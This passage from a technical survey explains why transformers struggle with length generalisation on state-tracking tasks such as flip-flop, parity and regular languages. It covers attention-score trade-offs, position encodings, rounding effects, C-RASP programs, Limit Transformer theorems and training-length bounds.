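To simplify, treat each instruction and its bit as one symbol. Suppose a head gives the symbol at position j the score

c + s·j if it is a write

s·j if it is an ignored symbol

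Two neighbouring writes differ in score only by s, so s must be at least m for the later one to lead by a margin of m. If the latest write is d positions back, the newest ignored symbol gains s·d from being more recent. For the write to lead that symbol by the same margin, c must be at least s·d + m, which is at least m(d + 1). With a margin of 3, c must be at least 33 for a write 10 positions back and 3,003 for one 1,000 positions back.

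If c has a fixed size, the head has to trade one ability for the other. This table shows the trade for c = 50:

| Recency slope s | Latest write's share in a long unbroken run of writes | Distance at which ignored symbols catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | about 17 |
| 1 | 63% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 500 |

With a steep slope, attention can pick out the latest of many writes, but only across a short gap. Making the slope gentler lets attention reach across a long gap, but it then mixes neighbouring writes together.

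*Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang et al., 2024) derives the same limit without assuming that the recency bonus is linear in position. If each position's bonus must exceed the previous one's by at least δ, the bonuses of two positions d apart differ by at least dδ. A content lead of Δ is too small to offset that difference once d exceeds Δ/δ.

As in the hand-built solution for FIRST, the network can still recover the answer for a while as the write loses attention, if the ignored symbols have the value zero. But the output shrinks exponentially with distance. With c = 50 and s = 3, a write 30 positions back gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the attention, which a 32-bit network rounds away when adding it to a number of ordinary size.

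### A weight that has to be exactly zero

Position codes that grow in proportion to the position offer a way out, because the bonus for writes can then grow too. With such codes, the score that the query at position i gives to position j can contain terms proportional to i, to j and to their product. One example is

2i + (1 + a·i)·j if position j is a write

(1 + a·i)·j if it is an ignored symbol

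If a = 0, the head scores the latest write highest at every length. The recency slope is 1, so an ignored symbol gains less than i over the write by being more recent, while the write has a bonus of 2i.

In their Proposition 4, Liu and colleagues prove that a one-layer, one-head transformer with linear position codes can work at every length only if a, the coefficient of i·j, is exactly zero. Their proof uses two strings. The first starts with a single write, followed only by ignored symbols. If a is positive, the recency slope keeps growing, and the ignored symbols eventually overtake the write. In the example above with a = 0.001, this happens just after position 1,000. The other string has a second write near the end. If a is negative, the slope eventually turns negative too, and the head attends more to the older write. With a = −0.001, this also happens just after position 1,000.

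A smaller a only postpones the error, because the term a·i·j can grow with the square of the length, while the other terms grow only linearly. Training need not make a exactly zero if a small value causes no errors at trained lengths. Sharper attention would not help either.

Liu and colleagues saw an error of this kind in a trained model. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer with linear codes on sequences of 500 symbols, then gave it a sequence of 834: a write, 32 do-nothing symbols, a second write and 800 more do-nothing symbols. Early positions attended to the latest write. At later positions, attention drifted, and by the end it was entirely on recent do-nothing symbols. They suggested the position codes as a possible cause, but did not measure the coefficient.

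The proposition covers one head with one kind of positional encoding. The next section discusses a broader proof that no program in C-RASP, a language of counting programs, can recognize flip-flop.

### Rare long gaps

For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used strings of 512 tokens, or 256 instructions. In training, 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% were writes and 10% were reads. A sparse test set had 98% ignores, and a dense one had 10%. The sparse set had longer gaps between writes and reads than the training data, but all the strings were the same length.

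Long gaps are rare in training. The bit after an earlier read also reveals the state, so the hard cases are reads that follow a long run of ignores. At least 50 consecutive ignores come before only about 50 of the roughly four million reads in a standard training run, but before almost a third of the reads in the sparse test set.

The standard transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on new strings with the training mixture, but it made some on both sparse and dense strings. Those error rates differed widely between random starting points and fluctuated during a single run, even while the model still made no errors on strings with the training mixture. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors on any test set in any of 100 runs.

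Seeing only the last few tokens can't alone explain the errors. A model with that limit would have no trouble with dense strings and would have to guess on most sparse ones, but the transformers got most of the sparse ones right.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data | by far the largest improvement; no errors in 6 of 25 runs |
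| 3 or 10 times as much ordinary data or training | fewer errors on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| More or fewer layers, heads or vector components | no consistent effect |
| Strong dropout on the embeddings, which randomly blanks half of them in training | about 100 times fewer errors on sparse strings |
| Fixed position codes instead of learned ones | fewer errors on dense strings, no clear effect on sparse ones |
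| A penalty on spread-out attention | about ten times fewer errors |

Only training on the rare cases could remove the errors entirely, and it did not do so reliably. Because this method works by exposing the model to long gaps, it may not prevent errors on gaps longer than those in the new training data.

The penalty on spread-out attention made attention more concentrated. In a six-layer model trained with it, one head put all its attention on the latest write, which is the ideal pattern. But some one-layer models put all their attention on the wrong write, often one near the start of the string. Liu and colleagues suggest that the causal mask may encourage this, because every later position can see an early symbol, so early symbols take part in more of the training examples. The models got stuck in this way more often when half the training symbols were writes than when a tenth were.

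They also tried five pretrained language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX-20B, on an English version of the task. Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats fruit, and the model has to predict whether the light is on. Larger models did better, but all five became less accurate as the sequences got longer.

Later experiments measured the error rates of smaller transformers on sparse strings, which have long gaps. Golovneva and colleagues trained four-layer models. With RoPE, the error rate rose from 1.8% on ordinary strings to 20.3% on sparse ones, and with absolute position codes it rose from 6.8% to 21.7%. *PaTH Attention*, a 2025 paper on another position encoding, reports that a one-layer RoPE model had error rates of 6.9% on ordinary strings and 40.3% on sparse ones, but made almost no errors on dense strings.

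### Filtering before counting

The conflict arises because distance includes the ignored symbols. If a head measured distance by counting only writes, the latest write would always be one step away, and neither the slope nor the bonus would have to change with the gap.

Golovneva and colleagues designed their encoding, CoPE, to count in this way. Each query gives every earlier token a gate between 0 and 1, and a token's distance is the sum of the gates from that token to the query. With gates of 1 at writes and 0 elsewhere, only writes add to the distance. CoPE reduced the error rate on sparse strings to 4.9%. The gates come from a sigmoid function, which never reaches exactly 0, so small errors can accumulate. For example, a gate of 0.01 at each ignored symbol adds 1 to the distance every 100 symbols.

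Threshold Relative Attention removes irrelevant tokens completely before it counts. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, designed it to test whether the conflict between content and position causes failures of length generalisation. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the usual dot products between the query and the keys, and remove every key whose score is zero or less.
2. Number the remaining keys from right to left, so that the nearest has distance 1.
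3. Multiply the weight of a key at distance k by δᵏ, where δ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the query's token, and apply softmax to the remaining keys only.

Here is an example with δ = 0.05:

| Symbol | write | ignore | write | ignore | ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Distance | 2 | removed | 1 | removed | removed |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

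Adding a thousand ignored symbols at the end would not change the weights of the two writes. Adding a thousand older writes at the start would hardly matter either, since each write gets a twentieth of the weight of the next one. The head only has to learn to score writes above zero and ignored symbols below zero, which does not depend on length.

Opper and colleagues trained four-layer models on the flip-flop data, with four random starting points for each type of attention. All the models were perfect on ordinary strings. On the other test sets, they got these shares of strings entirely right:

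| Attention | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| APE | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| RoPE | 72.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4% | 100% |
| CoPE | 95.1% | 100% |
| Threshold Relative Attention | 100% | 100% |

A dense string contains about 115 reads, and one wrong answer fails the whole string, so the low scores make errors look more common than they are. Even so, NoPE and RoPE fail on opposite kinds of string, as the trade-off between steep and gentle slopes would predict. NoPE, which has no built-in preference for recent symbols, handles long gaps well but does poorly when there are many writes.

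The Forgetting Transformer could in principle avoid the conflict. Each token has a learned gate, and the gates of all later tokens multiply its attention weight. If the gates were near 1 at ignored symbols and near 0 at writes, a new write would suppress the older ones and a long gap would do no harm. The trained models did not fully learn this. Opper and colleagues found that a two-layer version had weakened its preference for recent tokens to keep attending to writes.

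They then built a test in which the strings do get longer. The model has to return the symbol just before or just after the first or last occurrence of a trigger symbol. It trains on strings of up to 50 symbols and is tested on strings of 51 to 500. For the last occurrence, Threshold Relative Attention got at least 99.8% right, CoPE about 90%, the Forgetting Transformer 65% to 76%, and RoPE less than 40%. For the first occurrence, CoPE was perfect and RoPE scored about 99%, while Threshold Relative Attention scored 96% to 99%. Its built-in decay favours recent symbols, so it may suit some tasks less well.

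In *PaTH Attention* (2025), each token between a key and the query applies its own learned matrix to the key. A write can use its matrix to erase the part of earlier keys that identifies them as writes, so that only the latest write still matches the query. A one-layer, two-head model had an error rate of 0.0001% on sparse strings and zero on the other two sets.

These results are good evidence that the conflict causes most of the errors on flip-flop. They are weaker evidence about state tracking in general, because a write in flip-flop makes everything before it irrelevant, and no update in parity or permutation tasks does that. Opper and colleagues acknowledge that their decaying memory does not give the model full state tracking.

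### Rounding and the order of addition

So far, we have treated attention's sums as exact, so the order of their terms does not matter. But computers round after each addition, so any change in the order can change the result, as *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on reproducible training, explains.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 2²⁵ gives 2²⁵, because the next representable number is 4 higher. Adding 2²⁵, −2²⁵ and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding 1, 2²⁵ and −2²⁵ gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition. Two papers on the theory of transformers with rounding, *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) and *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026), therefore specify that sums run from left to right.

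Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, use this effect to build a flip-flop. The numerator of the attention formula stores −1, 0 or 1. To overwrite it, the head adds a number so large that the old value is lost in the sum, then subtracts the same number, which leaves 0. Adding 1 then stores a 1, while adding 0 leaves the stored value unchanged. All tokens get the same attention score, and the denominator is already so large that adding 1 no longer changes it.

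This changes which languages a transformer can recognise when it has fixed precision, a causal mask and no positional encoding. Li and Cotterell (2025) concluded in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that such a model can handle only automata that never return to a state after leaving it. That rules out the flip-flop, which can go from 0 to 1 and back. Nowak and colleagues get the same limit if the attention head discards every token whose contribution is too small to change the denominator. If the head keeps those tokens and adds from left to right, the model can recognise every star-free language, a class that includes flip-flop. This assumes that the parts of the network between the attention heads can compute any function on their finite sets of values.

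Even then, attention cannot track parity. The denominator can only grow until it stops changing. After that, repeating the same input moves each number in the numerator steadily up or down until it also stops changing, so the state cannot alternate between odd and even.

The claim that attention's sums ignore order is therefore false for floating-point arithmetic, but this is unlikely to help a trained model. Gradient descent normally uses the derivatives of exact addition, which don't reflect rounding, so they don't steer the model toward using it as memory. The software also doesn't have to add from left to right. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) treats that as one of many possible orders, and fast attention programs process the sequence in blocks. As *CertiSum* notes, two implementations with different fixed orders can disagree,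 so a model that stored its state in rounding errors could lose it on another machine. Exact accumulation rounds only once, at the end, so the order has no effect.

Li and Cotterell also trained 32-bit transformers without positional encoding on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. One task, LAST, depends on the final symbol, much like a flip-flop in which every symbol is a write. The best of 15 transformer runs reached 64.8%, while the LSTM scored 100% in every run. When the answer depended on the first symbol instead, the best transformer scored 100%. Rounding affected the sums in all these runs, but none of the models learned to use the rounding to find the latest symbol.

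## Two similar languages with opposite outcomes

The language (ab+bbaa)* contains every string made up of the blocks ab and bbaa. The language (ab+aabb)* uses the blocks ab and aabb instead. The + means "or", and the * means any number of repetitions, including none. For example, abbbaa belongs to (ab+bbaa)*, and abaabb to (ab+aabb)*.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from each language to give the automaton's state after every symbol. On longer strings, the models stayed accurate for (ab+bbaa)* but failed for (ab+aabb)*.

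The automata look much alike. This is the one for (ab+aabb)*, with each state named after the part of a block that the automaton has read:

| State | Next symbol a | Next symbol b | a's minus b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | error | 0 |
| a | aa | start | 1 |
| aa | error | aab | 2 |
| aab | error | start | 1 |

And this is the one for (ab+bbaa)*:

| State | Next symbol a | Next symbol b | a's minus b's |
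|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | b | 0 |
| a | error | start | 1 |
| b | error | bb | −1 |
| bb | bba | error | −2 |
| bba | start | error | −1 |

The last column shows the balance, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In (ab+aabb)*, the balance is 1 after both a and aab, but only the first can be followed by another a. The balance alone therefore cannot determine which symbols may come next.

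In (ab+bbaa)*, the balance also fails to separate two states, since it is −1 after both b and bba. But here a second count can separate them. Each bbaa block brings the balance to −1 twice, once with a b and later with an a. The second count is the number of b's that have brought the balance to −1, minus the number of a's that have done so. For abbbaa it goes like this:

| Symbol | a | b | b | b | a | a |
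|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After b the pair is (−1, 1), and after bba it is (−1, 0). All five states now have different pairs.

No extra count helps with (ab+aabb)*. A count is useful in long strings only if it returns to the same value whenever the automaton returns to the same state. Otherwise, repeating a block eventually pushes the count past every fixed number that a program compares it with, and those comparisons stop changing. The last b of ab and the last b of aabb both lead back to the start, where every useful count has its usual value, so a useful count changes by the same amount at both of these b's. It must therefore have the same value after a as after aab.

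In (ab+bbaa)*, this problem does not arise, because no symbol leads from two different states to the same state, apart from the error state.

### From RASP-L to C-RASP

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, first proposed predicting length generalisation by writing a program for the task. They started from RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer can express but that are hard for it to learn. Numbers are 8-bit integers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

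Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise in length if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only at trained lengths. For example, a program can copy a string with no repeated symbols by finding the latest output symbol in the input and writing the one after it. Models trained on such strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two different symbols, the program needs arithmetic on positions, and models failed on longer strings.

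Parity has no natural RASP-L program. Updating a running state needs a loop, which RASP-L lacks. The alternative is to add up all the bits and check whether the total is odd, but Zhou and colleagues saw no numerically stable way to do this for arbitrarily large totals. Their parity models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training.

RASP-L had two weaknesses as a theory. Nobody had defined it fully, so nobody could prove that a task has no program in it, and no theorem connected its programs with length generalisation. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed both with C-RASP, a small language of counting and comparing that already existed and that they extended with position operations. At each position, every line of a C-RASP program produces either a count or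 a true-or-false value. A line can:

- check which symbol is at the current position
- combine earlier true-or-false lines with "and" and "not"
- count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true
- add, subtract or compare counts, including constants

The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. Here is one for (ab+bbaa)*:

| Line | Definition |
|---|---|
| D | a's so far minus b's so far |
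| T | b's so far at which D = −1, minus a's so far at which D = −1 |
| Error | (D, T) is not (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 1), (−2, 1) or (−1, 0) |
| Accept | no position so far has an error, and D = T = 0 |

The first symbol that breaks the pattern always produces a pair not on the list. For example, an a right after the opening b of a block gives (0, 1).

These operations suit attention. A head that attends evenly to all positions outputs a count divided by the number of positions. Dividing two counts by the same number does not change which is larger, so majority takes a single comparison, while parity would need one for every possible total.

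Huang and colleagues also allow periodic and local operations on positions. A periodic operation checks where a position falls in a repeating pattern, such as whether it is even. A local operation counts only positions at a fixed, short distance. For example, a program can find the substring ab by marking each b that directly follows an a, then checking whether it marked any.

### Limit Transformers and an idealised learner

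No single transformer with learned position vectors covers inputs of every length, so Huang and colleagues define the Limit Transformer, a mathematical object for proofs that nobody trains. It has a fixed width and fixed precision but accepts inputs of any length. Its attention scores have an extra term:

score of position j for position i = q·k + φ(j, i)

where φ can be any function of the two positions. Two conditions then restrict what the model can do with positions:

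- PERIODIC: the position vectors repeat after a fixed number of positions.
- LOCAL: φ depends only on the distance between the two positions, and it is zero beyond some fixed distance.

Under these conditions, a head can pick out the previous symbol or all the even positions, but not position 23 of a long string or the position halfway back. Several constructions from earlier sections don't meet these conditions. The heads of the doubling network attend over distances that keep growing, and Chiang and Cholak's parity network uses the position code i/n, which never repeats.

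The main theorem is about an idealised learner, not gradient descent. For each context length n, this learner sees the correct outputs for every possible input up to length n/2. It then considers all the transformers with context length n that reproduce those outputs, and picks one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, several measures of the size of the weights, and, for each head, the term

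Σⱼ |p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|²

where p₁ and pⱼ are the position vectors of positions 1 and j, and K and Q are the head's key and query matrices. This term discourages attention between distant positions that depends on their positions alone. Without it, the learner could choose a transformer whose attention over untested distances is arbitrary. Each position's contribution must also be the same wherever the input starts within the context.

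Huang and colleagues prove that two statements are equivalent:

1. A Limit Transformer that satisfies PERIODIC and LOCAL computes the task.
2. The penalty stays bounded as n grows, and beyond some n, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n.

The learner therefore generalises to twice its training length once the training strings are long enough. The proof works by elimination. If a suitable Limit Transformer exists, the learner can always find a solution with a bounded penalty. This bound leaves only finitely many algorithms, because it limits the layers, heads, precision and weights, and because position matters only through a repeating pattern and a short window. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length and drops out when the training data reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

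The same theorem holds without positional encoding, if the Limit Transformer uses no position information either.

Every C-RASP program with periodic and local operations translates into a Limit Transformer that satisfies both conditions, so this learner is guaranteed to succeed on any task that has such a program. Nobody knows whether some Limit Transformers solve tasks that have no C-RASP program, so the lack of a program does not prove that the learner fails. Even for a task that no such Limit Transformer solves, Huang and colleagues prove failure only for some schedules of training lengths, and the test strings may have to be much more than twice as long as the training strings.

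The transformers in the theorem multiply their attention scores by log n, which prevents some of the dilution described in the section on reading one position. A trained model without this factor could therefore fail even on a task that has a C-RASP program.

### Strings of a's, parity and flip-flop

The language (aa)* contains the strings of a's with even length. No C-RASP program without position operations recognises it. Huang and colleagues prove this by following what happens as such a string grows.

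Every symbol is an a, so a line that only checks symbols has the same value at every position. Once a line's value stops changing, its count rises by one at each step if the value is true and stays fixed if it is false. Any sum of such counts then changes by the same amount c at each step. When a program compares this sum with a constant, the result eventually stops changing, whether c is positive, negative or zero. Lines that count the results of such comparisons settle in the same way, so the program eventually accepts every longer string of a's or rejects every one, rather than alternating.

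A program with one periodic operation solves the problem by accepting if the position is even and the string contains only a's. This fits an earlier finding by Bhattamishra and colleagues that a position code alternating between +1 and −1 lets a trained model solve this task.

Periodic positions do not help with parity, because the 1s can appear anywhere. A program that computed parity with periodic and local operations would have to work on strings made of identical blocks, each with s zeros, a single 1 and s − 1 zeros. The number s can be chosen to be a multiple of all the program's periods and larger than all its local distances. Each block is 2s symbols long, so every 1 falls at the same place in every repeating pattern, and no local operation reaches from one 1 to the next. The position operations therefore give no information about how many blocks there are. The program would have to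 decide whether the number of blocks is even by counting alone, which is the same task as recognizing (aa)* without positions.

Huang and colleagues model flip-flop with the language Σ*be*, where Σ* stands for any string of the symbols a, b and e. If a writes 0, b writes 1 and e does nothing, a string belongs to the language when its latest write is a 1. Suppose a C-RASP program could recognise this language. At each b, it could then use a local operation to check whether the string up to the previous position is in the language. If so, the previous write was also a b, and the program would have detected two b's with only e's between them. Andreas Krebs showed in 2008 that a logic of counting and comparing more powerful than C-RASP cannot detect this pattern, so C-RASP cannot recognise flip-flop either.

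The obstacle is the same as in (ab+aabb)*. Writing a 1 leads to the same state whether the memory held 0 or 1 before, so a count that stays bounded must have the same value in both states. The walker between two walls, from the section on constructions, has the same problem. A step left takes the walker to position 0 from either position 0 or position 1, so no C-RASP program without positions can track it, although two attention layers are enough at any fixed length.

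### Logarithmic communication

For tasks such as copying, Huang and colleagues use a different argument, in which Alice holds the first half of a string of length 2N and Bob holds the second. Bob wants to compute everything that a Limit Transformer satisfying PERIODIC and LOCAL computes at his positions. In principle, his positions can attend to all of Alice's, so he might need her entire half.

Alice only needs to send about log N bits, times a constant that depends on the transformer. Attention scores have fixed precision, and position affects them only through a repeating pattern or a short distance. Alice's positions therefore fall into a fixed number of groups, and positions in the same group get the same score from any given query. For each group, Alice sends the number of positions and the sum of their values, which Bob plugs into the attention formula. They do this once for each layer.

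Copying an arbitrary string needs far more communication. If a Limit Transformer of this kind could do it, Bob could check whether his half is identical to Alice's, which takes about N bits of communication for N-bit strings. When N is 1,000,000, log₂ N is only about 20. Limit Transformers of this kind therefore cannot copy arbitrary strings. They also cannot add n-digit numbers, because adding zero to a number copies it.

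The argument does not apply to finite automata. For parity, Alice could use one bit to tell Bob whether her half contains an odd number of ones. For flip-flop, she could send the value of her latest write. Parity and flip-flop need their own proofs because the state is difficult to compute, even though it contains little information.

### Tests on 17 and 125 languages

Huang and colleagues tested their theory on 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues assembled in 2020. They found C-RASP programs with periodic and local operations for 13 of them and proved that none exist for the other four. Nine of the 13 also have programs without position operations.

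The researchers trained one set of transformers with learned position vectors and one with no positional encoding. Training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the models predicted the possible next symbols, scored as in the parity experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues. Because the researchers tried settings in order of increasing size until one worked well up to length 100, only the strings of 101 to 150 symbols are an independent test.

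On those strings, the transformers with position vectors generalised to the 13 languages that have a program and failed on the other four. The transformers without positional encoding generalised to the languages that have a program without position operations.

Older measures of complexity do not predict these results. Dot-depth, one such measure, is 12 for the language of brackets nested up to 12 deep, which transformers generalised to, but only 2 for the flip-flop language, which they failed on. Circuit classes do not predict the results either. All 17 languages are in TC⁰. The smaller class AC⁰, which consists of the problems that fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can solve, contains flip-flop but not majority, yet majority has a C-RASP program and is easy for transformers.

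The 2026 study *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* used 125 languages, most of them generated at random from a grammar. The models were versions of GPT-2 without positional encoding. They trained on four-fifths of 10,000 strings per language, each up to 50 symbols long, and the rest were held out for testing. Test strings had up to 500 symbols. The researchers put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state only at the separators, because otherwise a model could often read the answer from the latest symbol. For example, whether a string ends in b depends only on its final symbol, but the task becomes a flip-flop once the string can also contain symbols that don't change the state.

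Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the languages with a C-RASP program and fell quickly on the others. But the researchers selected the models partly by their test results:

1. They tried 54 combinations of model size and learning rate, plus 24 larger ones if none of the 54 was perfect at trained lengths.
2. Among the combinations that were perfect at trained lengths, they chose the one with the best accuracy on the longest test strings.
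3. They retrained it from up to 1,000 random starting points, until five runs were perfect at trained lengths.
4. Their main results show the best of these five runs.

This procedure shows whether training can find a model that generalises, not how often it does. It makes the failures more convincing than the successes, because even the best models failed on languages without a program. The averages over the five runs show the same split. Neither using ten times as many training strings nor training on lengths up to 200 with 50 more complex languages changed the split.

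Li and Cotterell had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the length tests described in the previous section. Their transformers consistently failed on languages whose automata can return to a state after leaving it, including three that have C-RASP programs. The later study suggests that three languages may have been too few to judge by. The training labels also differed. Li and Cotterell gave one accept-or-reject label per string, while the later study gave its models the state after every symbol. Neither study tests whether the labels explain the different results.

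The theory also does not explain why the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed on longer strings of brackets nested at most four deep. This task has a short C-RASP program when the strings use only one type of bracket.

### Bounded nesting and a polynomial-time test

Huang and colleagues had to consider each language separately and either find a program for it or prove that none exists. The 2026 study gives a general rule for regular languages when the program uses no position operations.

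The rule describes the languages as combinations of brackets with bounded nesting. If a is an opening bracket and b is a closing one, the simplest case is (ab)*, with nesting depth 1. Depth 2 allows any number of these pairs inside an outer pair, and so on. Tracking such brackets requires a counter that moves between 0 and a fixed limit and produces an error if it leaves that range.

A regular language has a C-RASP program exactly when a cascade of such counters, arranged as in the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, can recognise it. The program for (ab+bbaa)* is one such cascade, since T counts symbols according to the value of D. But C-RASP lacks the Krohn-Rhodes building blocks, because it can express neither flip-flop nor any nontrivial group.

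To decide whether a given automaton qualifies, the study looks at each set of states that the automaton can keep returning to. It then repeats these steps:

1. Give each symbol a whole-number weight and each state a value, so that reading a symbol always changes the value by the symbol's weight. This is a system of linear equations.
2. Separate any states that have different values in some solution.
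3. Split each symbol into several versions according to the group of states it leads to, and solve the equations again.

The language has a program if the rounds eventually separate all the states, and has none if a round separates nothing new before then. Each useful round splits at least one group, so there cannot be more rounds than states, and the whole test takes polynomial time.

For `(ab+bbaa)*`, the first round gives `a` the weight 1 and `b` the weight −1, and the second separates the states `b` and `bba`. For `(ab+aabb)*`, no round separates the states `a` and `aab`. The language `(ab+bba)*` fails in the first round. Reading `ab` must return the value to its starting point, so the weights of `a` and `b` must add up to zero. Reading `bba` must do the same, so twice the weight of `b` plus the weight of `a` must also be zero. Both weights are therefore zero, and the round separates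 no states. Parity fails for a similar reason, because reading `1` twice returns the automaton to the same state, so the symbol `1` must have weight zero.

The test does not yet cover transformers with position vectors. Neither study's theory covers RoPE, which many language models use.

### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training length is large enough, but does not specify the length required. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

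The proof turns equations into strings. A program can require the numbers of x's, y's and z's in a string to satisfy an equation such as x·y = z. To do this, it accepts only strings of the form

xⁿ(zⁿ y **z**ⁿ **y**)ᵐ

where bold letters are extra symbols that help with the counting. Such a string contains n x's, m y's and n·m ordinary z's. By keeping running balances, the program can check that the blocks all have the same length. Several such pieces together can represent any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and the program then accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

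An algorithm that could calculate a sufficient training length could also be used to decide whether any such equation has a solution. It would be enough to test the program on every string up to that length. If the program accepted none of them, it would have to be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, and the equation would have no solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for every such equation. The required length must therefore grow faster than any function a computer can calculate.

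This result describes the worst case among all programs of a given size. Its proof uses languages that need unbounded counting, so it does not show that (ab+bbaa)* or any other particular automaton needs very long training strings.

For more restricted programs, there are bounds that one can calculate:

| Programs or transformers | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|
| One level of counting | polynomial in the largest constant in the program |
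| Two levels, without constant terms | exponential in the largest constant |
| Counts with positive coefficients only | exponential in the size of the program |
| Transformers that also round inside attention | exponential in precision, width and number of layers |
| Two levels in general | no computable bound |

The first two rows come from Chen, Ma and Li (2025). Their two-level programs have no constant terms, so they cannot recognise brackets with bounded nesting, which requires checking that the balance stays below a limit such as 4. Izzo and colleagues (2026) also derived bounds for one-layer and two-layer transformers, but they assumed smooth feedforward networks, while simulating a C-RASP comparison seems to require a sudden jump.

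The exponential bound for positive coefficients cannot be improved. A program can check for at least 2²⁰ a's using a constant of 21 binary digits, but no string shorter than about a million symbols distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything. Programs with positive coefficients also cannot subtract one count from another, so they cannot recognise even (ab)*, let alone (ab+bbaa)*.

Knowing a sufficient training length does not tell us how many examples are enough, because the idealised learner sees every string up to that length. For example, in a capped version of parity, a string is in the language if its number of ones is odd and less than 100. A C-RASP program can check whether the number of ones is 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99. To discover the cap, a learner needs a string with an odd number of ones above 99. The idealised learner sees many such strings once its training strings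 reach 110 bits, but fewer than one in 10²⁰ random strings of that length meet this condition. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* leaves open how many examples such tasks need in general.

With a lower cap, the same trick gives a C-RASP program for parity on strings of at most eight bits, but Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed to learn this task at all. A C-RASP program therefore does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a solution, even at trained lengths. The tests on 125 languages could not have revealed this problem because the researchers who ran them kept only models that were perfect at those lengths.

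## Modular addition and permutation composition

C-RASP cannot express any nontrivial group, so the theory in the last section gives no reason to expect length generalisation in either modular addition or permutation composition. Order matters in only one of these tasks. Comparing them is therefore a good way to test a common explanation of why transformers struggle with state tracking:

1. An attention head adds up the values it reads.
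2. A sum is the same in any order.
3. Many state updates, such as permutations, have different effects in different orders.
4. Attention therefore cannot combine such updates correctly.

### The argument from commutativity

The premises are true of a single attention step. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that, without positional information, reordering the inputs of self-attention only reorders its outputs. Rounding can make a sum depend on order, but the trained models in the flip-flop section did not learn to use this effect.

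The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because a head doesn't have to add up the updates themselves. Two heads can copy two updates into separate parts of one vector. For the cup permutation 213 followed by 132, this gives

(213, 0) + (0, 132) = (213, 132)

The summed vector records which update came first, even though adding the two terms in either order gives the same result. A feedforward network can then look up the combined permutation, 312, in a table with 36 entries for three objects or 14,400 for five. The doubling network does this in every layer, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same method for parity.

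A fixed number of layers is enough to track state in solvable groups. Liu and colleagues built a new network for each length, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that a single network with averaging hard attention can handle every length if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length. Blocks of layers stacked according to the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition can solve every solvable state-tracking problem and, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, these transformers can solve no others. The dividing line is therefore solvability rather than commutativity, since many solvable groups are not commutative. In this construction, recalling the latest write takes one layer, even though the order of writes matters, while addition modulo a prime takes eight.

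Results for fixed precision contradict the argument more directly. The transformers of Nowak and colleagues, which use left-to-right rounding to express the flip-flop, provably cannot track parity or count modulo any other number, no matter how many layers or heads they have. They can express a task where order matters but fail on tasks where it doesn't, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. The proof does not extend to models with positional encodings, because it requires each symbol to have the same effect wherever it appears.

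The argument does explain a difference between single layers. Merrill and colleagues modified a linear recurrent model so that each input selects the matrix that updates the state, and it learned permutation composition with one layer. A simple model of this kind computes

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁

where A(xₜ) is the matrix for input xₜ. After three inputs, the state is A(x₃)A(x₂)A(x₁)h₀. Matrix products generally depend on order, so one recurrent layer can compose permutations directly, while one attention layer without positions can only average.

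### A theorem about softmax attention

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, presents a broader impossibility theorem. It considers two requirements for a model that turns sequences into outputs:

- The output for two sequences joined together is the output for one followed by the output for the other.
- Sequences that multiply out to the same group element get the same output.

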